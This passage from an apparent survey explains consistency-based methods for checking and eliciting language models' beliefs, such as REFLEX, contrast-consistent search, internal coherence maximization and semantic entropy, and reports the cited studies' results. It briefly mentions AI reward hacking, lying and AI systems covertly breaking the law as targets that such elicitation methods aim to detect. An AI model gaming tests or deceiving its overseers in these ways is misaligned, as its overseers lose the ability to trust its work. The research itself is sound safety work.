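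The version that worked best used an inference classifier like ConCoRD's, instead of the rules taken from "because", to determine how the statements were related. Jung and colleagues tested it on three sets of true-or-false questions about common sense and facts, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Accuracy | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 asked directly | 58.1% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
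| Majority vote over 20 explained answers | 61.4% | 60.8% | 70.5% |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5% | 69.5% | 85.2% |

The gains are large, but GPT-3 started not far above chance. On Com2Sense, accuracy was 65.6% without the classifier, so about half of the improvement depended on a second model trained on labelled data. With only one round of explanations, accuracy was 61.3%, so the improvement also depended heavily on examining the explanations themselves.

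Consistent and true explanations did not guarantee a correct answer. Of 50 questions that the method got wrong, 42% had accepted explanations that were entirely factual. Many of these questions had no clear-cut answer.

### How REFLEX builds a graph of beliefs

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, objected that maieutic prompting never checks whether the model believes the rules. It also cannot use rules that need two premises together. Their system, REFLEX, does both. It uses Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to write reasons and to judge statements and rules.

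One example in the REFLEX paper is the question "Which animal gives live birth?", with the options "giraffe" and "spider". When asked about each option separately, Entailer answered yes to both, with higher confidence for the spider. REFLEX handles the question in five steps.

1. It turns the options into statements: "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth".
2. It asks Entailer for premises that would together entail each statement. For giraffes, these are "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". For spiders, they are "rodents give live birth" and "a spider is a rodent". It then asks for reasons for the premises, and so on, up to five levels deep.
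3. It adds the negation of each statement, such as "spiders do not give live birth", with reasons of its own. A rule asks for exactly one of each pair to be true.
4. It asks Entailer whether it believes each statement and whether the premises of each rule really imply the conclusion. The answers supply the labels and weights.
5. It adds the rules that at least one option must be right and that preferably no more than one is. The solver then finds the cheapest set of changes, which may include breaking a rule.

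Entailer believed both that spiders give live birth and that they do not. To see how this contradiction helps, suppose the penalty is 0.8 for changing Entailer's belief about giraffes, 0.9 for changing its belief that spiders give live birth, and 1.0 for accepting both options. With nothing else in the graph, the solver would change the belief about giraffes, because that carries the smallest penalty.

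The solver also has to consider the negation, "spiders do not give live birth", which carries a penalty of 0.7 if changed, and the rule that supports the giraffe answer, which carries a penalty of 0.9 if broken. Giving up the giraffe answer now has a total penalty of 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.4, because the solver must also break that rule and change the negation. Keeping both options has a penalty of 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7. Giving up "spiders give live birth" still has a penalty of only 0.9, as long as Entailer does not believe that a spider is a rodent. REFLEX made this last repair and chose the giraffe.

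A typical graph contains several hundred statements. The solver takes less than a millisecond per question, but each request to Entailer takes about two seconds. Building a graph therefore takes about ten seconds if as many requests as possible run at once, and minutes if they run one after another.

### Why accuracy stayed flat

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of 339, 500 and 784 multiple-choice questions. Consistency is again the share of triggered rules that the system obeys.

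| | Consistency, Entailer alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, Entailer alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The rise in consistency shows mainly that the solver worked as intended, since it minimises violations of the same rules that the score counts. The three changes in accuracy amount to a gain of about two questions, a gain of about five and a loss of about two. On the separate part of EntailmentBank that the researchers used to tune REFLEX's settings, accuracy had risen from 78.6% to 81.8%, but most of that gain did not carry over to new questions.

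They also examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong. The shares are approximate, and a question could have more than one cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | 30% | REFLEX answered that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung. It had no rule that one lung is enough. |
| False belief left uncorrected | 30% | It believed that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. |
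| Bad rule | 10% | It inferred that spiders catch prey with trickery, because some animals do and a spider is an animal. |
| Ambiguous statement | 10% | It denied that mountain glaciers could "always" provide fresh water, since they will not always exist. |
| Several valid answers | 10% | It found good reasons for filling a beach ball with water as well as with oxygen. |

The two largest groups explain much of the flat accuracy. A model that omits a person's second lung from its answers may also omit it from its rules, leaving the solver no conflict to find. Confident false beliefs can also lead the solver to overturn a correct one. For example, Entailer had correctly rejected the statement that river deltas could always provide fresh water, but REFLEX accepted it because Entailer's two false beliefs about reservoirs implied it.

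The same operation corrected an answer about ice. Entailer's answer was that heating ice does not leave a puddle, but it also rated as true that heating makes ice melt and that melting results in a puddle. REFLEX changed the first belief to fit the other two. In both cases two confident beliefs outweighed a third, and only the facts about ice and deltas distinguish the good repair from the bad one.

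On ambiguous questions and those with several valid answers, the system's beliefs may be true and still not match the answer key. The sample contains only wrong answers, so it does not show how many of these questions Entailer alone would have got right.

ConCoRD scored higher on BeliefBank partly because the task is different. Every yes-or-no answer counts there, so removing a false "yes" raises the score. On a multiple-choice question, Entailer alone already picks the option it is most confident in, so a rule against choosing two options adds little. REFLEX may also have corrected supporting beliefs without changing its score, since nobody checked whether those hundreds of statements were true.

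The source of the rules probably affected the results too. ConCoRD and the best version of maieutic prompting got their links from a second model, while REFLEX used Entailer for both beliefs and rules. But the systems also differed in their models and questions, so we can't tell from their scores how much each difference contributed.

### An answer with a traceable justification

Kassner and colleagues argue that REFLEX is valuable because it gives each answer a justification that a reader can trace, without making the answers worse. They do not present it as a way to raise accuracy. They call the justification *faithful* because the solver chooses the answer from the beliefs in the graph. When a language model simply writes an explanation, that explanation may have played no part in producing the answer. They make no claim about how Entailer reasons internally.

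A faithful justification can still be false, like the one about river deltas. But it shows the reader which belief to question, so someone who knows that delta water can be salty could find the mistake. Kassner and colleagues did not test whether these justifications make mistakes easier for users to find.

REFLEX also builds a new graph for every question. Calanzone and colleagues object that a solver can guarantee consistency only among the facts it receives in one call, so a belief it corrects for one question may reappear in the next. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across questions.

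### Later tests

In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For each claim, the model wrote statements that the claim implied or contradicted. A program then chose the most probable set of true-or-false labels that respected these links. This raised accuracy on the CREAK benchmark from 71.7% to 77.7%.

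Training worked better than repairing answers one at a time. Akyürek and colleagues had Llama 2 write its own claims, repaired them in the same way and trained the model on the result. Accuracy rose to 83.5%, compared with 77.5% without the consistency step. They supplied no labels for these claims, so this is good evidence that a model's own rules can improve its accuracy.

Consistency and accuracy still did not always improve together. On pairs such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland", the original model accepted both statements 34.4% of the time and was 63.2% accurate. After training only on claims and their contradictions, it accepted both 12.0% of the time and was 72.0% accurate. Adding implications raised accuracy to 73.0% but also raised the rate of accepting both statements to 19.2%.

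The model's rules also needed checking. In another version, the model wrote claims related to the test questions, and training on these gave 84.5% accuracy. Adding implications and contradictions lowered accuracy to 80.3%, but it rose to 85.5% when the model first double-checked that each of these links was valid.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their training, without the consistency step, helps if the model's initial answers are right often enough and seeing a correct related answer makes the model sufficiently more accurate. If the initial answers are right 80% of the time, seeing a correct one must raise the chance of answering the next question correctly by a factor of at least 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, for example from 0.6 to 0.75. As with Lewis's witnesses, the method depends on answers that already have some credibility.

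A related design replaces the solver with a formula for weighing arguments. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had a model write arguments for and against a claim and score each one. If the supporting argument scores 0.85 and the opposing one 0.70, the claim's confidence moves 15% of the way from a neutral 0.5 towards 1, reaching 0.575, and the system calls the claim true.

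The two best versions were 83% and 80% accurate on medical claims with OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 85% when the researchers simply asked the model. Smaller models sometimes gained a few percentage points. Like Kassner and colleagues, Freedman and colleagues think the main benefit is the explanation. If a user raises the score of a supporting argument, confidence in the claim cannot fall.

Stronger reasoning models also contradict themselves. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) asked models about simple relations among 11 to 51 objects, and even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were not fully consistent. Repairing the answers recovered the true relations when few were wrong. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a way to check answers to several questions about one case file. The model translates each answer into logic,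 and a solver looks for a group of answers that cannot all be true. This group, much like one of de Kleer's nogoods, then guides a local repair.

*FactReasoner* (2025) also uses a graph of entailments and contradictions, but it links a model's claims to documents retrieved from an outside source. According to *FactCorrector* (2026), every claim starts with a probability of 0.5, regardless of how confident the model was, and its links to the documents then raise or lower that probability.

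## Finding the truth without labels: contrast-consistent search and internal coherence maximization

The solvers described so far start from a model's answers, which may be less accurate than the information inside the model would allow. A model that learned to imitate people's writing may repeat a popular misconception even if its internal state distinguishes that misconception from the truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which tries to find this distinction directly. CCS ignores the model's answers and reads its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. Without being given labels for which statements are true, it looks for a pattern in the activations that, like truth, a statement and its negation never both have.

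### Opposite and confident scores

CCS turns each question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both versions, and a probe gives each one a score between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that it is true. The probe multiplies the activations by a set of weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over all questions:

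loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as probabilistic coherence requires. A probe could achieve that by giving everything a score of 0.5, so the second term gets smaller as one of the scores approaches 0.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
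| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). The first row gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is yes. The second row gives 0.15, so the answer is no. The loss is the same in both rows, so it does not distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the more accurate one, which requires some labels. They also suggest a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and".

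A probe could also reach a loss of zero by giving 1 to every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 to every text that ends in "No". To prevent this, the program averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from the activations of each one, then does the same for the "No" texts. The main difference left within a pair should be that one version is true and the other false.

On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models. Asking the same models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of each new one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because UnifiedQA behaved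 much the same when the added answers were correct, so the unusual prompt itself may have confused it.

Consistency may also have contributed little to these results. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction in which the differences between the two sets of activations in each pair vary most. This method does not require opposite scores, but it was right 70.1% of the time, only about one percentage point less than CCS.

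### Other features satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a low CCS loss is no sign that a probe has found truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe sets p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Then

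loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0 + 0.

The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe's final answer is h, so a probe that counts words has the lowest possible loss, the same as a perfect probe for truth.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes, using a corrected loss whose second term rewards scores near 1 as well as near 0. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for some question. Replacing each score with 1 minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. Both terms of the loss are 0.01 before and after the change. Each question can be reversed separately, so for any probe and any set of answers to the questions, there is a probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss as the original.

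These theorems concern what probes could learn under the loss, but training might still favour truth. A probe can read only features that the activations represent in a suitable form, and the number of words may not be one of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what probes learn in practice, training 50 for each setting from different random starting weights. In their main tests, probes used the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

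The researchers first added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Next, they described a character called Alice in the prompt as an expert and gave her opinion of each review, which they had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This happened less with a smaller model trained to follow instructions, but its probes also predicted Alice's opinion when the prompt repeated it several times.

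A third test left Alice's opinion unstated. She sorted texts by topic, and the examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies but did well on other topics. PCA was less affected here.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the film test, a probe could have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, without representing her as someone with beliefs. Either way, it did not detect what the review said. They also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Both methods most likely succeed because truth is usually the most prominent difference within a contrast pair. When something else is more prominent, they tend to find that instead.

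Adding more rules of logic would not necessarily help. A model can better predict text by many kinds of people if it represents what political groups, superstitious people or famous individuals believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent, so a probe for one of them could pass any number of consistency tests. This is a practical version, within a single model, of the old objection to coherentism that a coherent system may have an equally coherent rival.

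### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, kept a few simple rules and added a second requirement, that the labels should predict one another. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), works on a large batch of statements and searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score

U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

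To calculate *mutual predictability*, a program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others as examples, and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The result is high when the labels all follow one idea that the model can recognise, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The number α sets how much predictability counts compared with contradictions.

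The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without doing the task. The only rule is that A and B cannot each be more harmless than the other, so statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, as do 3 and 4. Four of the sixteen possible sets of labels obey this rule. Wen and colleagues don't give probabilities for the example, so those in the second column of this table are invented.

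| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | U with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −6.44 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The third set is consistent but follows no recognisable idea, since it labels lying as acceptable and hacking tests as unacceptable. The second set follows one but reverses the usual meaning of "harmless". A CCS probe could not tell the first two sets apart, because its loss is the same when every answer is reversed. ICM can distinguish them, because the model has already learned how people use words like "true" and "harmless".

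The last row shows why the method needs rules. If every label is "true", each one is easy to predict from the others. The two contradictory pairs count twice each, once in each direction, and with α = 1 this penalty rules the set out. But Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, which would score the all-true set higher (−14.3) than the correct set (−21.1). They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their program also repairs contradictions as it goes.

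1. It gives random labels to a few statements, usually eight, and removes any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another statement, preferring those that a rule connects to statements it has already labelled. The model chooses the likelier label for it, given all the current labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries every consistent combination of labels for the two statements and looks for the one with the highest score.
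4. It keeps the result if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it sometimes keeps the result anyway, but less often as the search goes on or if the fall is large.

The third step allows a correct new label to overturn an incorrect old one. The fourth lets the search escape a set of labels that no single change would improve. The program can also relabel a statement, which helps it recover from bad starting labels. When the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

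### How accurate the labels were

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label training examples, trained a model on those labels and tested it on new examples. Their models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained. TruthfulQA contains questions about popular misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school math problems with proposed solutions. In both, the task is to judge whether an answer is right.

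| Accuracy | Contrast-consistent search | Training on ICM's labels | Training on GPT-4o's labels | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |

ICM came within about a point of training on the correct labels in both cases. The comparison with CCS is less direct, because CCS trains only a small probe, while the researchers used ICM's labels to train the whole model. But they also gave CCS an advantage by using the test labels to pick the best layer of the network for it.

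On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

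One experiment with ICM shows especially clearly that labels can be consistent without being accurate. Five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and said which was by the man. The consistency rule was that if post A is more likely than post B to be by a man, B cannot be more likely than A. Anyone who picks one post from each pair obeys this rule, even by tossing a coin. The human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. ICM used the same rule and reached about 80%, so the rule cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

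Wen and colleagues also tested ICM without the rules. Results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label. Across tasks, removing the rules often left the best run as accurate as before but made bad runs more common. They conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to the accuracy, and that the rules mainly prevent degenerate labelings, such as marking every example true.

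Mutual predictability can only find concepts that the model already has. The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involved the sun. In another test, they added random errors to correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels still worked better as examples for the model, probably because even their errors fit the model's understanding of the task.

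### Simpler methods do nearly as well

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM are necessary. They measured how much of the performance gap each method closed between a model given no examples and the same model given correctly labelled ones. Giving the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of this gap, depending on the dataset, because even these examples show the model what the task is and how to answer it. Much of the improvement over asking a model directly therefore doesn't require the labels to be true or consistent.

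Their best simple method labels some examples, repairs contradictions, and uses the results as examples for labelling the next batch. On GSM8K, it finds the solution the model is most confident in, then marks as true every solution with the same final number and the rest as false. This method closed 83 to 100% of the gap when the labels were used as examples in the prompt, and 91 to 99% of the corresponding gap when they were used for training.

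Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the most useful parts of ICM are this repeated labelling, known as *bootstrapping*, and the enforcement of consistency. They give the consistency rules a larger role than Wen and colleagues did. On Alpaca and GSM8K, repairing a model's first answers and training on them was nearly enough to match the correct labels. The two accounts partly agree, because bootstrapping also chooses each label based on other labels, which probably makes the labels more predictable from one another. But a rule that picks the most confident of several competing answers clearly does more than rule out a set in which everything is labelled true.

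The TruthfulQA result needs a larger correction. Wen and colleagues describe its rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the program required two answers to a question to have the same label whenever the answer key gave them the same label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the key gives the proposed answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label. The program therefore had to label all four true or all four false, and since they contradict one another, "all false" was the obvious choice. The rule used information from the answer key, so the 90.9% figure doesn't come from a method entirely without labels. The GSM8K result doesn't have this problem, since its rule compares the numbers in the solutions.

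Shrivastava and colleagues also could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code and the same settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had finished 256 examples. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop. ICM was slow because it keeps recalculating how well each label fits all the others. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

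When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by around ten points. None of the simple methods without labels matched that. They mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50 to 55% accuracy. A model can learn something new from more correct labels, but training on its own labels mostly brings out what it has already learned.

### Why agreement with oneself can help

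Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set:

coherence = log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second, given the first) + log₂ P(third, given the first two) + ...

The model that supplies these probabilities is the *prior*. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Coherence in this sense differs somewhat from what philosophers mean by the word, since a set of unrelated answers scores well if each is probable enough on its own. The negative of coherence is the number of bits that an efficient code based on the prior needs to write down the answers, so a more coherent set takes fewer bits.

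In their example, a model predicts which sauce someone uses on burgers and on fries. There is a 30% chance that the person uses mayonnaise on both. Otherwise, they use mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of the four combinations has a 17.5% chance. The most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

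Mayonnaise for both is the pair most likely to be entirely right, but it does not give the most correct answers on average. Mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries are each right 35% of the time, so guessing those two averages 0.7 correct answers, compared with 0.6 for mayonnaise for both. The most coherent set of answers can therefore be less accurate than a set of separate best guesses, even when the prior's probabilities are exactly right. As Merricks argued about belief systems, it is not always best to maximise the chance that a whole set is true.

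The main result, Theorem 5.5, applies when someone has correct labels for only some questions. They choose the set of answers that maximizes accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the set. The theorem gives a minimum for the chosen set's accuracy, which holds with probability 1 − δ for very small δ. This minimum is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that produced the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best prior in practice, because it has learned from the largest available sample of text.

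The guarantee is weak, as they acknowledge, because a method with the highest guaranteed minimum can still do worse than others in ordinary cases. The minimum can also be too low to be useful. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, all labelled, and the prior gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9. Describing the correct answers then takes about 152 bits, and the theorem applies only if log₂(1/δ) is much larger than that. If it is ten times larger, the main term in the formula subtracts √(2 × 1,520 / 1,000) = 1.74 from the accuracy. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the guaranteed minimum is below zero. The theorem is better understood as a reason to use a good prior than as a guarantee of accurate answers.

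It also assumes some labelled questions, which ICM does not use. For programs that maximise coherence alone, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture and an informal argument. They suggest that pretraining has already supplied the supervision, so staying close to a pretrained model has an effect similar to fitting labelled examples.

Qiu and colleagues use the same idea to answer the objection that the most coherent set of answers might be a conspiracy theory. Most such theories conflict with what the model learned in pretraining, so the prior gives them a low probability. This is a good answer for errors that the training text mostly contradicts, but it doesn't help with errors that the text mostly repeats, since the prior may then assign the false answers a higher probability than the true ones. They leave open whether the prior contains enough information to identify the truth.

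In their experiments, a model with one billion parameters repeatedly answered 100 GSM8K problems, using its answers to some of them as examples for the rest. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires the correct answers. In early attempts, some runs settled on highly coherent answers with low accuracy, so the researchers mixed in samples based on the starting examples to counter this.

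### What happens when truth is not the most prominent feature

The datasets in these tests made the task easier than it might be in practice. They contained about as many true statements as false ones, every statement had a definite answer, and no other feature was more prominent than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapping on datasets without these advantages. Bootstrapping stood in for ICM because it needs much less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels. The paper also tested a method that trains a probe on easy labelled questions and applies it to harder ones.

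The first tests added a distracting feature to pairs of GSM8K solutions. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. This may be because an expert's opinion is more prominent to the model than punctuation or grammar. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed stopping CCS from picking up such features by grouping similar contrast pairs and adjusting each group's activations separately. Canavan and colleagues found that this did not help much against the professor's opinion.

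A second dataset, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. One prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing and the other about whether it was factually correct, two properties that were unrelated in this dataset. With the political prompt, all the methods mostly labelled statements by political leaning, as they should. With the factual prompt, nearly all of them still did, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes. The labels could therefore be coherent and easy to predict from one another even when they tracked political leaning instead of factual correctness.

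Many practical uses also involve rare failures, so the researchers trained the methods on sets of computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe and tested whether they could pick out malicious ones. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. No method that learned from these unlabelled commands exceeded 75%. The probe trained on easy labelled questions reached 87% with the larger of two models but only 67% with the smaller one. But unbalanced data did not always hurt performance. CCS and PCA did at least as well when every GSM8K solution in the training set was wrong as when half were right, though they did significantly worse when every solution was right.

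The last tests mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. An ideal method would score the solutions near true or near false, and the political claims in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in all scores that came from differences among the mathematics solutions. This share is 50% if a method spreads its scores for political claims as widely as those for mathematics, and close to 100% if it scores all the political claims near the middle. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well.

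ICM is unlikely to do better on such claims, because it has to label every statement true or false. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei have since applied it to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. A coherent set of labels can show what view a model has learned on a moral question, but not that the question has a factual answer.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and adding labelled easy questions to the training. Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Failures would also be hard to notice in use. These methods are most useful for questions that people cannot answer, such as whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways they would miss, so nobody would have the labels to reveal a mistake.

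## Asking the same thing many ways

Internal coherence maximization compares the labels of hundreds of statements at once. Another kind of check takes less computation and needs only one question and no rules about the subject. A program asks the model the question several times, or in several ways, and sees whether the answer changes. Hase and colleagues' figures already showed that a changing answer is more likely to be wrong. The remaining problems are how to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and what to conclude from an answer that never changes.

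### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tackled the first problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Entropy is a standard measure of how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. They calculate it in three steps.

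1. Sample answers. The program asks the model the same question ten times.
2. Group them by meaning. A language model or an inference classifier, like the one in ConCoRD, compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France.
3. Compute the entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group, then

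semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ...).

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the ten answers fall into groups of seven for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All "Canberra" | 0 |
| All "Sydney" | 0 |
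| 7 Canberra, 2 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 0.80 |
| 7 Sydney, 2 Canberra, 1 Melbourne | 0.80 |
| 5 Canberra, 5 Sydney | 0.69 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so a false answer given ten times scores 0, exactly like a true one.

This is the version that works from text alone. The standard version weights the groups by the probabilities the model gives to its answers, and performs about the same. Both depend on the grouping, which can be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, a model answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service "in 1998" and, on other tries, "on 1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers into separate groups and wrongly flagged them.

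Long texts need an extra step, because a model asked twice for a biography may write about the person's family the first time and their career the second. Farquhar and colleagues had a program split each biography into single claims and, for each one, write questions that it would answer. The original model answered the questions afresh, and the program computed the entropy of its answers and the original claim taken together.

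### Which errors it covers

Researchers usually compare these methods by *AUROC*, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Semantic entropy also beat a classifier trained on labelled answers (0.69), although it needed no labels itself.

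The method targets *confabulations*, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Farquhar and colleagues exclude common misconceptions and other errors learned from training data, false statements made in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They still conclude that confabulations were a main source of error, because the trained classifier could in principle detect other kinds of mistake but did worse than their method. Their models dated from 2023 or earlier, and the mix of errors may have changed since.

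### Cross-examination

Asking a model different questions about a claim gives it new ways to contradict itself, which repeating one question does not. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) does this by borrowing cross-examination from the courtroom. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. A second model, the examiner, writes questions about it. After reading the replies, the examiner may ask follow-up questions, for at most five rounds, and then judges the claim correct or incorrect. The same model can play both parts with different instructions.

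In their example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus was, and whether Hera has anything to do with marriage. The examinee now answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the goddess of marriage, and the examiner rejects the original claim. The examiner worked out which questions could expose a conflict, so nobody had to supply a rule.

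Cohen and colleagues tested this on up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the examiner caught 76 to 84% of the false claims, and 82 to 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking the model "Are you sure?" caught only 18 to 36% of the false claims. These models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

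They credit part of the success to the follow-up questions. Without them, GPT-3's F1 fell from 78.0 to 68.3 on one dataset. But the 78.0 came from the majority vote, and a single examination with follow-up questions scored only 68.5, so most of the difference probably came from voting. On the other three datasets, the follow-up questions added between 0.4 and 3.9 points to a single examination.

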